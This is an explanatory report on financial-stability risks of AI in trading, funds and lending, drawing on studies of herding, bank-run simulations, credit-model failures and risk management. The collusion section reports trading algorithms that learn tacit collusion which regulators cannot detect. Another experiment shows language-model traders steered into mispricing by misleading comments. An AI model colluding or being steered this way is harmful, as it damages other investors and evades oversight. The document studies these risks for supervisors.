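The study is a limited guide to how AI-run funds would behave in a crisis. About a quarter of the observations come from stressed months, so only seven or eight of the 30 months can have been stressed, and most of these belong to one episode, the rise in US interest rates in 2022. Markets fell slowly over months in that episode, whereas a bank run or flash crash would put very different pressures on a fund. Monthly data would also miss a fund selling everything on a Tuesday and buying it back that Friday.

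Many of the funds were also small. Judging by the summary statistics, half of the observations come from funds with less than about $4m. The calculation gives a percentage change in a small fund's holding the same weight as an equal percentage change in a large fund's, although the large fund's trade would affect the price far more.

Leung and colleagues also caution that prospectuses may be inaccurate and that people may still have made some of the decisions. Managers choose whether to use AI, and those who like mathematical trading strategies might have traded alike even with older tools. Matching funds by age, focus and size can't rule this out.

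### How much money AI runs

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) used a stricter search and found far fewer funds. For *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025), its staff searched 825,000 regulatory and marketing documents from 44,000 EU funds for the phrases "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". They then read the passages to exclude funds that merely invested in AI companies. They found 145 funds that said they used AI in investing, some of which had since closed. The number on the market rose from 57 in early 2020 to 115 in mid-2023, then fell to 106 in early 2024.

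Those 106 funds managed just over €13bn, about 0.1% of the money in the EU's standard type of retail fund. AI seemed to be the main driver of investment decisions in only about 30% of them, and those funds held 5% of the €13bn, or roughly €650m. Only one fund mentioned using generative AI, in a marketing document.

Over the previous three years, investors had mostly withdrawn money from these funds, which nearly always attracted less new money, relative to their size, than other EU funds. ESMA found that they performed neither significantly better nor significantly worse than the rest. This gives investors little reason to rush into them, so the herding that Adrian fears is unlikely to come soon from funds marketed as using AI.

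Estimates of how common AI-driven funds are vary a great deal. ESMA also cites a search of US mutual funds by Praxmarer and Simon (2024), which comes out close to its own:

| Search | Funds searched | Funds found to use AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leung and colleagues | 87,090 share funds | 4,827 | 5.5% |
| ESMA | 44,000 EU funds | 145 | 0.3% |
| Praxmarer and Simon | 44,582 US mutual funds | 103 | 0.2% |

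Part of the gap probably comes from the search terms. The Hong Kong researchers included older statistical methods such as decision trees and cluster analysis, which ESMA's staff did not search for. ESMA's separate search for language-processing methods added only nine funds. A broad definition makes AI-driven funds look common, but many of the funds it includes differ little from the mathematical funds of twenty years ago. Very few funds meet a narrower definition closer to what Adrian has in mind.

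All three searches depend on what funds disclose, and most managers who use AI don't advertise it. In a survey of asset managers by the consultancy Mercer, which ESMA cites, 54% said they used AI in their investment strategies or research, but only 14% considered it a key part of the investment process. A fund whose manager has AI summarise company reports but picks the shares personally wouldn't appear in ESMA's count. Its trades could still become more like other funds' trades if their managers relied on summaries from the same model.

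Public data are scarcest for the firms that could do the most harm. ESMA's sample is mostly retail funds, with little coverage of alternative funds such as hedge funds, and none of the fund studies covers firms that trade only with their own money. Those firms may use AI much more. Trading firms told the Dutch markets regulator that machine learning played some part in 80% to 100% of their algorithms on the Euronext exchange, according to a footnote in the IMF's chapter. IMF staff warn that this can include programs that only generate signals. Even so, it suggests that AI is used far more widely in trading than the AI-run ETFs, which hold less than $1bn in total, would indicate.

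The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, said in November 2024 that supervisors also have little consistent data on AI use. In a passage that Money and Banking quotes, it added that authorities have even less information about lightly regulated firms. IMF staff expect AI to shift more trading towards such firms, because banks have older computer systems and face stricter rules on explaining their models.

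The fund counts also stop in the first half of 2024, and AI has improved a lot since then. Patents suggest that firms were preparing to use it. According to Abbas and colleagues, AI featured in 19% of patent applications on algorithmic trading in 2017 and in more than half every year from 2020. Many patents never become products, but the people IMF staff consulted in 2024 also expected sophisticated AI to play a greater part in trading decisions within three to five years, or by 2027 to 2029.

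At a conference with China's central bank on 3 December 2026, IMF head Kristalina Georgieva still named possible herding by AI agents in markets as one of several growing vulnerabilities, according to 杜's (2026) report for Yicai, *全球央行迎宏观调控新课题，潘功胜、IMF总裁共议AI挑战*. She also called for more complete and timelier supervisory data on the financial dangers of AI.

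## What experiments with AI investors show about herding and collusion

Fund records show what AI-driven funds bought and sold but rarely why. If fifty funds sell the same share in the same month, they may have copied one another, run similar models or read the same bad news. The difference matters most in crises, which are rare, and trading firms keep their models secret. Researchers have therefore built small artificial markets, filled them with AI investors and changed one condition at a time. These experiments can isolate a cause, which is rarely possible with market data, but they leave out most of what surrounds a real trading program, such as loss limits and risk managers.

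### A run on a mutual fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues describe one of the most detailed of these experiments in *Ex Machina* (European Central Bank working paper no. 3225). They put AI investors into a mutual fund that can suffer something much like a bank run.

The fund has 50 investors with one share each. Twenty of them always stay. Each of the other 30 must decide, without talking to the rest, whether to redeem the share now (sell it back to the fund) or stay until the fund's investments pay off. Redeeming brings a certain payment of 1. To raise that 1 in a hurry, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and the investors who stay bear the loss. If W investors redeem, each one who stays gets

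2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments.

At a θ of 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems, compared with 1 for redeeming. If all 29 others redeem, staying pays only 0.79. The break-even point is 20 redemptions, so an investor should stay if they expect fewer than that and redeem if they expect more. When θ is below 0.5, redeeming is best whatever the others do, and when it is above about 0.77, staying is. Between those values, a full run and no run are both possible in theory.

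Anand and colleagues filled the 30 places with two kinds of AI in turn. The first was Q-learning, which learns by trial and error which action earns more. A Q-learner starts with no information about the rules and keeps a running estimate of what each action earns at each level of θ. After every round, it replaces the estimate for the action it took with 90% of the old estimate plus 10% of the latest payoff. It acts mostly at random at first, and later almost always picks the action with the higher estimate. The researchers trained these investors 25 times, for 500,000 rounds each.

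The language-model investors got no practice. Each was a separate request to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with the payoffs set out in the prompt. The researchers chose R1 because they could read its written reasoning.

In run after run, the Q-learners all redeemed when θ was below 0.558 and all stayed when it was higher. Staying becomes worthwhile at that threshold for an investor who assumes that every other investor is tossing a coin. The language models agreed with one another when θ was very low or very high but split in between, although all 30 had received the same instructions. They correctly calculated how many redemptions would make staying a mistake but differed over whether that many investors would leave. Some predicted that everyone would see the benefit of staying, while others treated the other investors' choices as coin tosses or planned for the worst case.

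Anand and colleagues then added the risk of default. The fund paid its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average payoff unchanged. The language models behaved as before. The Q-learners redeemed far more and switched to staying only when θ reached about 0.85, well above the level at which staying is the better choice regardless of what other investors do.

The researchers attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too. Suppose θ is 0.8 and everybody stays, so that staying earns 1.6 on average. Each default multiplies a Q-learner's estimate of the payoff from staying by 0.9, so five in a row take it from 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain payoff of 1 from redeeming. Five straight defaults occur about once in 3,000 tries, so they happen often over such long training. The learner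 then redeems and gets no more data on what staying would have earned, so its estimate is never corrected. Its exit also lowers the payoff for those who remain.

The Q-learners were much less prone to run when defaults were milder. Their switching point fell by about 20 percentage points when a failed fund paid back 0.75 instead of nothing and the average return stayed the same. Slower learning delayed the run but did not prevent it.

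In another variation, each investor saw a slightly inaccurate private estimate of θ. This made the language models' reasoning more consistent, and they all expected the others to redeem below some cut-off. At a θ of 0.55, 14 stayed and 16 left, because their estimates differed. The Q-learners still redeemed too much when the estimates were poor, but small differences in what they saw were enough to stop them all leaving together. This supports Adrian's emphasis on similar signals.

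A market of Q-learners might run from a sound fund, but a supervisor could predict it, while a market of language models would run less and be harder to forecast. The experiment is a narrow basis for judging language models in general, because it used one model making a single decision and never put the two kinds of AI in the same fund. The prompt's wording also affected the results. The model redeemed less often when the researchers removed every mention of funds and investing.

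### Whether language models follow the crowd

Leaving a fund because others may leave can be sensible, but it often isn't sensible to copy other people's trades against your own information. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee, two economists in the US Federal Reserve system, tested whether language models do this. They repeated a 2009 experiment in which Cipriani and Guarino had studied 32 finance professionals in London.

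In this game, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Traders act in turn, and each sees the current price, all earlier trades and a private hint that is right 70% of the time. A trader herds by ignoring the hint to join the majority, so many investors making the same trade is not enough to count as herding here. Hansen and Lee used four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, none newer than early 2025.

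The models followed their own hints in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the game, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models disregarded the hint altogether in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals, and when the models did so, they traded against the crowd.

Some of this independence came from poor reasoning. In one version, joining the crowd would have been profitable in more than a third of decisions, but the models never did it. In another, the price had dropped from 50 to about 15 after four sales in a row, and a model with an unfavourable hint bought. It reasoned that the hint alone implied a value of 30, and ignored what the four sellers probably knew. When Hansen and Lee told the models when herding would be profitable, they did herd, though still reluctantly. A trading firm would presumably give its models similar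 guidance. The models had also picked up human habits, and made very few rational decisions when a red hint meant good news and a green one meant bad news.

The result is weaker evidence about Adrian's worry than it seems, because every hint was private and the computer drew each one separately. Real trading programs often read the same headline, so they may all sell at once without copying each other. Hansen and Lee leave both that problem and the use of one model by many firms to other researchers.

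Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, found that language models acting as bank depositors can withdraw in large numbers. They tested seven leading models in a game where a bank had 15 depositors, all using the same model, who could withdraw in any of 12 rounds. The bank would have survived if its depositors had stayed, but it failed in 77% of games. With four of the seven models, it failed every time. In a similar game, in which lenders decided whether to renew a company's loans, the company defaulted in 83% of cases.

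This looks like the opposite of the European result. One likely reason is that the DeepSeek investors decided once, while these depositors could watch the bank weaken and react. Another is that depositors reported a probability of withdrawing each round, and the computer drew the outcome. A depositor who reports only a 5% chance each time has a 46% chance of leaving within 12 rounds, so mild doubts could add up to a run. The simulation also had no human depositors for comparison, so we can't tell from the 77% whether AI depositors run more than people do.

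Fu and colleagues also changed the rules to let depositors form a coalition whose members gave up the right to withdraw freely. With the same models, the failure rate fell from 77% to 26%. The coalitions worked best when many depositors joined early, before withdrawals began to trigger more withdrawals.

### When traders share a model or a source

In July 2025, economists at the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, warned that people who trade on a chatbot's suggestions would likely end up with correlated strategies because the models had learned from similar data, Paperjam reported. The economists did not present an experiment to support this argument.

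Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested the basic idea outside finance. They asked people and 16 language models to name, for example, a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some earned a reward for giving the same answer as an unseen partner and others for giving a different one:

| Reward for | Two people agreed | Two copies of one model agreed |
|---|---|---|
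| Matching | 31% | 72% |
| Differing | 3.5% | 27% |

Pairs of different models showed the same pattern more weakly. A falling market rewards investors who differ, since someone has to buy while the rest sell, but copies of one model were bad at making different choices even when they had a reason to. But naming cities is very different from trading. In *TrustTrade* (2026), trading agents built on a single small model, GPT-4o mini, often reached different decisions in identical market conditions. Firms that rent the same model may still trade differently if they build different systems around it.

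Renting different models may not prevent similar trades, either. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 invented trading situations. They removed the part of each model's trades that reflected the gap between the price and the asset's fair value. What remained was still correlated across models, and more strongly between more capable ones. Whether two models came from the same company made no detectable difference.

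Averaging over any number of such models would remove only about half the variance of these leftover trades. That corresponds to a correlation of nearly 0.5, which by the earlier arithmetic is high enough that few orders cancel out. The link with capability is less certain because it comes from 21 pairs of only seven models, so the pairs overlap heavily. The models were also mostly small or mid-sized, and did not include today's strongest.

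Ross and colleagues also ran a simulated market in one asset, whose fair value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. They replaced random traders with language models, a few at a time. The more language models there were, the more closely the price followed the fair value. Acting alike helped here because the models had good information and all pushed the price toward the fair value.

The researchers then showed every model the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the fair-value figure was 25% to 30% too high. When only language models traded, pricing errors reached five to seven times those in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in the test, traded in the right direction 42% of the time. With neutral comments, all the models had always traded in the right direction.

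This test is extreme because the comments came close to ordering the models to trade on the lower figure, and no trader had another source of information or specialized in betting against obvious errors. Still, it shows that the same models can steady or disrupt a market, depending on the information they receive.

Experiments have had conflicting results on whether mixing different models helps. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), prices mostly stayed near fair value whether the traders all used one model or several, and bubbles were weaker than those people usually produce. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models and got more worrying results. Their market has six forecasters and an asset worth 60, and the price rises whenever the average forecast does. When models traded only with copies of themselves, some kept the price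 near 60 and others drove it to more than five times that.

In markets that mixed different models, the same combination could produce calm prices in one run and repeated bubbles in the next, even if only a minority of the models formed bubbles on their own. Advanced models that had priced the asset sensibly among themselves began to follow the trend when others did, because they were rewarded for accurate forecasts and prices were following the trend. Gemini 3 Flash earned more by doing this and made prices more volatile. Participants with different designs can end up pushing prices in the same direction, as happened in the May 2010 flash crash.

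Adrian's statement that volatility rises when many models respond to similar signals therefore holds only if the signals are misleading or the models gain by leaving before others. The type of AI also matters, because default risk set off a run among Q-learners but not when DeepSeek's model was trading. So Anand and colleagues want regulators to collect data on the types of AI that market participants use and how firms train them.

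### Collusion without communication

At Sintra, Adrian raised a different danger, that "agentic trading may promote collusion" and add to systemic risk when fully agentic systems deal with one another. He expected regulators to find such collusion hard to detect because the strategies may be opaque and change quickly.

The main research on AI collusion in securities markets is *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025). They define AI collusion as algorithms learning to coordinate their trades, without any agreement or message, and so earning more than they would under competition. They thank Adrian for comments, so he evidently knew of the work.

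Collusion in a shop means high prices. Among traders with good information, it means trading less. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is really worth $112, and every thousand shares they buy raises the price by $1. These figures are invented, but the logic is that of the paper:

| Thousands of shares bought | Resulting price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 each (competition) | $108 | $16,000 each |
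| 3 each (collusion) | $106 | $18,000 each |
| 4.5 and 3 (one cheats) | $107.50 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

Both investors do better if they both hold back, but each is tempted to cheat. Their restraint hurts everyone else because it keeps the price further from what the share is worth.

Dou and colleagues simulated such a market with Q-learning traders and found two ways in which collusion arises. In the first, the traders respond to the last price move. If it was moderate, they all keep trading cautiously. If it was sharp, which suggests that somebody traded aggressively, they all trade aggressively for a while and the extra profit disappears. Nobody programs this punishment, and the algorithms don't know who their rivals are. They learn that caution is more profitable after small price moves and aggression after large ones. This form of collusion works only if the price reveals what others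 did, so it breaks down when there is a lot of random trading.

Collusion then arises in another way, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". A trader that places a large order just as others happen to buy gets a poor price. It lowers its estimate of what large orders earn and stops placing them, so it never learns that it was only unlucky. When all the traders make this mistake, they all stop placing large orders, and all of them profit. The cause is much the same as in the hot stove effect, but the result is different. Summarizing the mutual-fund experiment in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) call collusion a "win-win" for the algorithms and the rush to redeem a "lose-lose".

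Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, argues that this is not collusion because collusion requires a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say there is none. He has a point about blame, but the effect on other investors is the same whatever the behavior is called. The missing agreement also makes the problem awkward for regulators, because competition law relies on evidence of communication or shared intent, and an investigator would find neither here.

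It is unclear how quickly real algorithms could learn to do this. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) simulated two firms selling products, with pricing algorithms that used a more modern learning method. The algorithms could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, and in 36% of simulations the punishments they had learned made it unprofitable to cheat for one round. Completing 50,000 rounds would take 137 years for a shop that changes its prices once a day, but 14 hours for a program that trades every second.

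These findings make Adrian's remark plausible, but they come from simulations, mostly of learners far simpler than the agentic systems he described. Anand and colleagues do, however, cite a 2024 study by Fish and others in which language models that set prices also learned to collude. Collusion is also a different danger from herding, because colluding traders trade less aggressively instead of rushing into the same trades. It is linked to crises only indirectly, through liquidity, which Dou and colleagues found that collusion reduces.

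### A pattern in bank shares

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Herding and Systemic Fragility in Financial Markets*, Sabkha and Jbir looked for Adrian's contrast between calm and stress in real prices, using the daily share returns of major US financial firms from 2010 to 2025. They measured each firm's use of AI from the text of its annual reports, and herding from how much the firms' returns differed each day. When the market moves a lot, returns normally spread out because some firms are affected more than others. If returns bunch together instead, researchers take it as a sign that investors are buying or selling the firms as a group.

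They found that herding was no stronger on average where firms used more AI. When AI use was higher across the whole group, financial stress was lower in normal times, but herding was stronger when markets were bad, especially after 2017. This pattern is very close to what the IMF warns about.

The design cannot show that AI was the cause. It uses returns on shares in banks and other financial firms, and anyone may have been trading those shares. A bank that uses AI to catch fraud would count as an AI adopter, even though that doesn't affect how a pension fund in another country trades the bank's shares. Bank shares also fall together when bad news hits all banks, so bunching may have nothing to do with AI.

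The timing also makes it hard to attribute the stronger herding to AI. The herding is linked to AI use across the group as a whole, which is a single series over time. If that series mostly rose, as mentions of AI in annual reports probably did, its effect would be hard to separate from that of anything else that grew over the same years, such as investment through index funds, which buy and sell bank shares as a block. The years after 2017 also include the pandemic crash of 2020 and the US bank failures of 2023, when bank shares would have fallen together even if no bank had used AI.

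## AI in credit assessment

A bank may take a year or more to discover that it has made a bad five-year loan, while a fund can discover a bad trade within seconds. A flaw in a lending model can therefore affect many loans before anyone notices it. At Sintra, Adrian questioned how such models would perform when money is scarce, borrowers' habits change and defaults rise.

### From application to loan

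*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) describes how a typical US car loan works. The dealer sends several lenders an application listing the buyer's income, housing costs and chosen car. Each lender gets a credit report and calculates a risk score, often with a formula from a specialist firm. Software combines the score with other measures, such as the size of the loan relative to the car's value. It then approves the application, rejects it or passes it to a human analyst, who may ask for a larger down payment or a guarantor.

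The score stands for a probability of default, the chance that the borrower will stop repaying. Lenders turn this into money with a standard formula:

expected loss = probability of default × share lost on default × amount lent.

If a $20,000 loan has a 3% probability of default, and the lender would lose half the money in a default, the expected loss is $300. The interest has to cover this as well as the lender's borrowing and running costs. If the true probability is 6%, the expected loss is $600 and the lender has charged too little. After paying out the loan, the lender watches for missed payments and other signs of trouble, and updates its estimate.

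Lenders did all of this with statistics long before machine learning. A traditional scorecard gives points for each fact about the borrower and adds them up. FinRegLab, an American non-profit research group, explains in *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026) that machine learning can pick up combinations of facts. A large credit card balance might mean little for someone with a steady salary but a lot for someone whose income has just fallen. Lenders can also feed in new data, such as the payments in and out of a bank account. FinRegLab thinks this can reduce both mistaken refusals and loans to people who can't repay. Generative AI also helps with paperwork, and banks told Adrian they see it mainly as a way for loan officers to get through more information.

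Some of the best evidence for these gains comes from *Rise of the Machines*, a randomized experiment in car lending by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams. Loans assessed by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than those assessed by people, and their default rate was 6.8% lower in relative terms (a 5% default rate would fall to about 4.7%). The algorithm and people did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the algorithm did better on risky and complicated ones, where human decisions got much worse.

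Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, report on workshops that European supervisors held with 13 banks using AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. The banks said that AI let them lend more with fewer defaults, but they struggled to put a financial figure on the benefit. For credit scoring, they mostly used models built from decision trees rather than the language models behind chatbots. Decision trees sort borrowers through a series of questions, such as whether income exceeds a certain amount.

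### Car loans in the pandemic

The car-lending experiment took place in stable conditions. Khoei examined what happened when conditions changed, using about 180,000 loans from the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen between 2018 and 2022. Both companies left noticeably more decisions to software once a borrower's credit score passed certain thresholds, such as 720 at Nissan. Borrowers just above and just below a threshold are nearly alike, so comparing their defaults can show the effect of automation.

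Khoei found no significant difference in defaults between automated and human decisions on loans made before the pandemic. Among loans made after it began, automated ones were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within a year and 14.3 points more likely within three years. The direction of the result is more believable than its size. The 14.3-point figure is hard to take literally, because only 2.7% of all the loans in the sample defaulted within three years. Crossing a threshold raised the chance of an automated decision by only about 8 points, so that figure comes from scaling up a difference in defaults of roughly one point.

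A broader comparison found a smaller effect. At lenders that automated everything, defaults within three years rose by 2.6 percentage points more than at lenders that also used human analysts. The effect was largest among borrowers with low incomes or low credit scores.

Khoei's explanation is that the analysts had information the software lacked. Payment holidays and government cheques had temporarily raised many borrowers' credit scores, and some industries were obviously about to lay off workers. Loans approved by analysts became smaller and shorter relative to automated ones, which fits this account, although the data don't record what the analysts were thinking. The gap later narrowed, probably because lenders retrained their models on newer loans.

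These results concern automation more than AI. The data show whether software or a person made the decision, and some of the software may have been little more than a scorecard with fixed limits. But a machine-learning model also depends on past loans, and a lender can't retrain it on a new kind of recession until borrowers have begun to default.

### Why economic data may not fix the model

In *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, Tan (2026) trained models on US mortgages from the boom before 2008 and tested them on mortgages from the crisis, across a sevenfold change in the default rate. Adding two public economic series as ordinary inputs, an obvious way to account for the state of the economy, made the predictions worse. Data from a boom contain little information about how a slump affects borrowers.

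Tan got better results by using the same two series to change how the model weighed each borrower's history. In the replication that Tan treats as the confirmed result, the gain was small, at 0.006 to 0.013 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 means the model ranks every defaulter as riskier than every borrower who repays. Lenders also need accurate predictions of the default rate, and a model could rank all its borrowers correctly but still predict a rate of 3% when the true rate is 6%.

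Falling default rates can also hide the problem. In the mortgage data behind *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers* (2025), defaults among borrowers with low credit scores dropped from 6.36% in 2006 to 2.77% in 2010. A lender that looked only at these rates would have concluded that low scores had become safer, but a model based on pre-crisis lending underestimated the risk of these borrowers after the crisis. Defaults fell because banks had become so strict that the low-score applicants they still accepted were stronger in other ways, which more than made up for the harsher economy.

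### Ten lenders with the same error

One lender's mistake is mostly a problem for its owners, but lenders that use the same model can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose ten lenders each have $1bn in loans and use the same model, which predicts that 3% will default. They expect to lose half the money on those loans, so each plans for a loss of $15m. If the model misses a rise in defaults to 6%, each loses $30m, and together they lose $150m more than they planned for.

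If the lenders instead made independent errors of the same typical size, some would predict too many defaults and others too few, and the typical combined error would be $15m × √10, or about $47m. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two lenders' errors, the formula used earlier for funds' orders gives about $111m. Partly different models therefore offer much less protection than models with independent errors.

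Different models can also make the same error because they use the same data. American lenders get credit reports from the same three national bureaus, and payment holidays during the pandemic inflated credit scores no matter which lender used them.

The model accounts for only the part of the $150m loss that another method would have avoided by refusing some loans, making them smaller or charging more for them. A recession that doubles defaults would hurt ten lenders even if each had its own excellent model or relied on human loan officers.

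An unexpected loss of $15m would not necessarily bankrupt a lender. Suppose each lender funds its $1bn of loans with $80m of its own capital and borrows the rest. Interest covers the expected loss, but the extra $15m reduces its capital to $65m. To restore its 8% capital ratio without raising new money, the lender would have to shrink its loans to about $810m. Across all ten lenders, that is a reduction of nearly $1.9bn, more than twelve times their combined unexpected loss.

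A lending error could become systemic through a second-round effect. A company that can't renew its loan may lay off staff, who then miss their own payments. Those defaults enter every lender's data and raise the models' estimates of risk, so all the lenders tighten credit again. If the lenders had different models, a company refused by one might still get a loan from another.

### When models cut off credit

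American small businesses experienced a similar withdrawal in March 2020. *Models behaving badly* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2025) uses daily records from a platform that connects small firms with online lenders, which rely entirely on statistical models and verifiable data such as bank statements. Applications more than doubled at their peak, and the applicants were more creditworthy than before. In the second half of the month, loan offers fell to less than a tenth of their peak, and many lenders stopped operating on the platform.

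Until then, the lenders had barely changed their terms, even for firms that the pandemic was likely to hit hard. Ben-David and his colleagues conclude that the lenders kept using their models until they realised the models no longer worked, and then stopped lending. Traditional banks, which also know many of their borrowers personally, kept lending. But online lenders generally have no deposits to lend, so frightened investors could have caused part of the collapse even if the models had still worked.

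By contrast, in the third quarter of 2025, the AI model at Upstart, an American lending platform, detected signs of economic trouble and tightened its lending standards. Upstart (2025) told investors that applications had risen by more than 30% from the previous quarter, while the share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reports that chief executive Dave Girouard admitted the model was "overreacting" but preferred that to a model that underreacts, because the model had since corrected itself.

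Girouard's preference makes sense for a single company. An analyst quoted by American Banker said the model was more cautious than the rest of the market, so many rejected applicants could probably borrow elsewhere. If most lenders had used the same model, a false alarm would have cut credit across the economy. The online lenders' models had the opposite weakness in 2020. They reacted too little, and the lenders then switched them off. A model that tracks the economy closely protects the lender better but is more procyclical.

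Evidence from Italy suggests that AI does not always make lending more procyclical. *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending* (Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi, 2025) compares banks that used AI for credit scoring with those that didn't, before and during the pandemic. Only 9 of 124 banks used it at the start of 2019 and 14 of 117 at the end of 2020, but they were large and accounted for about 38% of the sample's lending in December 2019.

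Banks without AI tended to protect long-standing business customers in the crisis by offering them more credit and lower interest rates. Banks with AI gave such customers no extra protection, but took less advantage of them in normal times. Their lending to these firms depended more on how each firm was doing than on the state of the economy. The effect on firms' investment and hiring was small. Gambacorta and his colleagues also cite a study by Branzoli and others, in which Italian banks that used more AI increased their business lending more than other banks did during the pandemic.

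### Explaining a refusal

When a lender rejects an applicant using a scorecard, it can show where the applicant lost points. A complex model may combine hundreds of facts, with the effect of each depending on the others, so there may be no short and accurate reason for a rejection. Lenders use explanation tools that estimate how much each fact contributed. The Financial Stability Institute's *Managing explanations* (2025) sets out the weaknesses of these tools, which Global Relay summarises in *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative*. An explanation may not match what the model did, and a tiny change in the data can produce a completely different explanation.

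When a lender doesn't know what its approvals depend on, the risk is to financial stability as well as fairness to applicants. In 2020, payment holidays inflated credit scores. A bank could have allowed for this if it knew its model relied heavily on those scores. Otherwise, it would have seen only a healthy flow of apparently good applicants. Pedro Machado, a member of the European Central Bank's Supervisory Board, similarly argues in *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (2026) that a bank can't truly control a model it can't explain in terms that help it make decisions. He adds that biased historical data can lead a bank to underestimate risk as well as treat people unfairly.

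European supervisors found that a few of the 13 banks lacked full insight into how some of their models reached results. In US car lending, analysts who take over an application also can't fully see why the software referred it to them. This makes their judgment a separate check, but it also makes it harder to notice when the software keeps making the same mistake.

### Agentic lending

Adrian expects more lending to become agentic, with AI arranging and monitoring loans largely by itself. He called these lending decisions "a little bit black box" and a key challenge for supervisors, according to The Star's *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026).

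Banks have automated credit assessment to different degrees. In McKinsey's *The future is agentic*, Marcus Chromik says Deutsche Bank uses agents in corporate credit reviews, beginning with drafting-heavy work such as financial analysis. The British business lender Allica went much further in 2026, when it began live tests of an agent that takes a loan request from an ordinary email and returns a decision within minutes, with no human involved. According to nocash.ro's *Allica Bank introduces fully-automated agentic AI loan decisions in minutes* (2026), the agent writes back if information is missing, analyses what it receives and then calls the bank's decision engine. The engine that assesses the borrower may therefore be fairly conventional, even though the process around it is new.

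Agents that also rewrote their own rules would be a bigger change. *Agentic AI for Autonomous, Explainable, and Real-Time Credit Risk Decision-Making* (2026) describes agents that keep learning from whether borrowers repay. None of the 13 European banks let a model keep learning once it was in use, because they wanted it to stay stable and open to audit. If a model changes every week, last month's test may no longer apply. Lenders whose agents learn from the same recession could also end up with similar rules without intending to.

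Learning from repayments has another weakness, similar to the hot stove effect among the simulated fund investors. A lender sees repayments only on loans it makes. If an agent stops lending to restaurants after a run of defaults, it gets no new evidence about restaurants and may keep refusing them long after their business has recovered. Lenders can avoid this by approving a few such loans as a test, but may be reluctant to in a recession.

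Agentic lending could also remove the people who would take over when a model fails. During the pandemic, car lenders that had automated everything had no analysts available. Even lenders with analysts moved only 2.6% of their loans from software to people, because the analysts were already busy and new ones took a long time to train.

### Better screening against shared mistakes

AI's defenders can argue that better screening should leave lenders with fewer bad loans in a recession, and that if lenders also use different data, their mistakes should overlap less. Some historical evidence supports this argument. Pierri and Timmer, cited by Gambacorta and his colleagues, found that banks with more information technology before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans during it and lent more. However, Bao and Huang, cited by Khoei, found that in China late payments rose substantially on loans from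 financial technology firms in the first six months of the pandemic, while they stayed stable on bank loans.

AI lending has not yet been through a full credit cycle at anything like its present scale. The pandemic was a severe shock, but governments guaranteed loans and supported incomes, and lenders let many borrowers postpone payments. Stress since then has been uneven. PYMNTS's *Earnings Show AI Lending Platforms Scaling Originations* reported that write-offs at OppFi, an American short-term lender, rose from 42% of revenue in the fourth quarter of 2024 to 45% a year later. Executives attributed part of the increase to inflation, and one lender's results can't show how AI would perform in a recession.

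A long rise in unemployment without widespread payment relief would provide a much clearer test of AI credit assessment. Supervisors could take loans made in the same month to similar borrowers and compare predicted with actual defaults, separately for lenders that used AI and those that didn't. If AI lenders made smaller errors, and those errors differed from one lender to the next, the results would support the argument that AI improves screening. If their errors were smaller on average but all went in the same direction in the worst months, Adrian's worry would be justified, even though most lenders had individually made a sensible choice. Supervisors would also need to check whether borrowers refused by one AI lender could still get a loan from another.

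## AI in risk management and in supervision

The July post's section on risk management and supervision is almost entirely about supervisors. Firms also have their own risk managers, who check that traders and lenders don't take on more risk than the firm can bear. Three weeks earlier, at Sintra, Adrian had said that AI could help these managers identify fraud, notice odd behaviour by employees and analyse complex trading books.

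### What AI does for risk managers

Banks mostly look for suspicious payments with fixed rules, such as an alert for every large cash deposit. Criminals avoid the alerts by splitting a large sum into small transfers, while honest customers keep setting them off. According to the BIS's *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), it is not unusual for 95% or more of money-laundering alerts to be false alarms. In an experiment called Project Aurora, the BIS used machine learning to search whole networks of payments for patterns such as money that passes through several accounts and returns to where it started. The software found up to three times as many complex laundering cases as the rules did, with up to 80% fewer false alarms. But the data were artificial, and part of the gain came from pooling many banks' records, which a bank working alone doesn't have.

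Software can monitor employees in a similar way. It learns a trader's usual pattern of orders and cancellations, then flags departures, such as trades that appear just after each monthly check and vanish before the next. One French market operator uses a model like this to detect market abuse by its users, according to *The Use of AI by Financial Market Participants in France* (2026), a survey by the AMF, the French markets regulator. The model writes a short analysis for each alert, which staff check before anyone acts.

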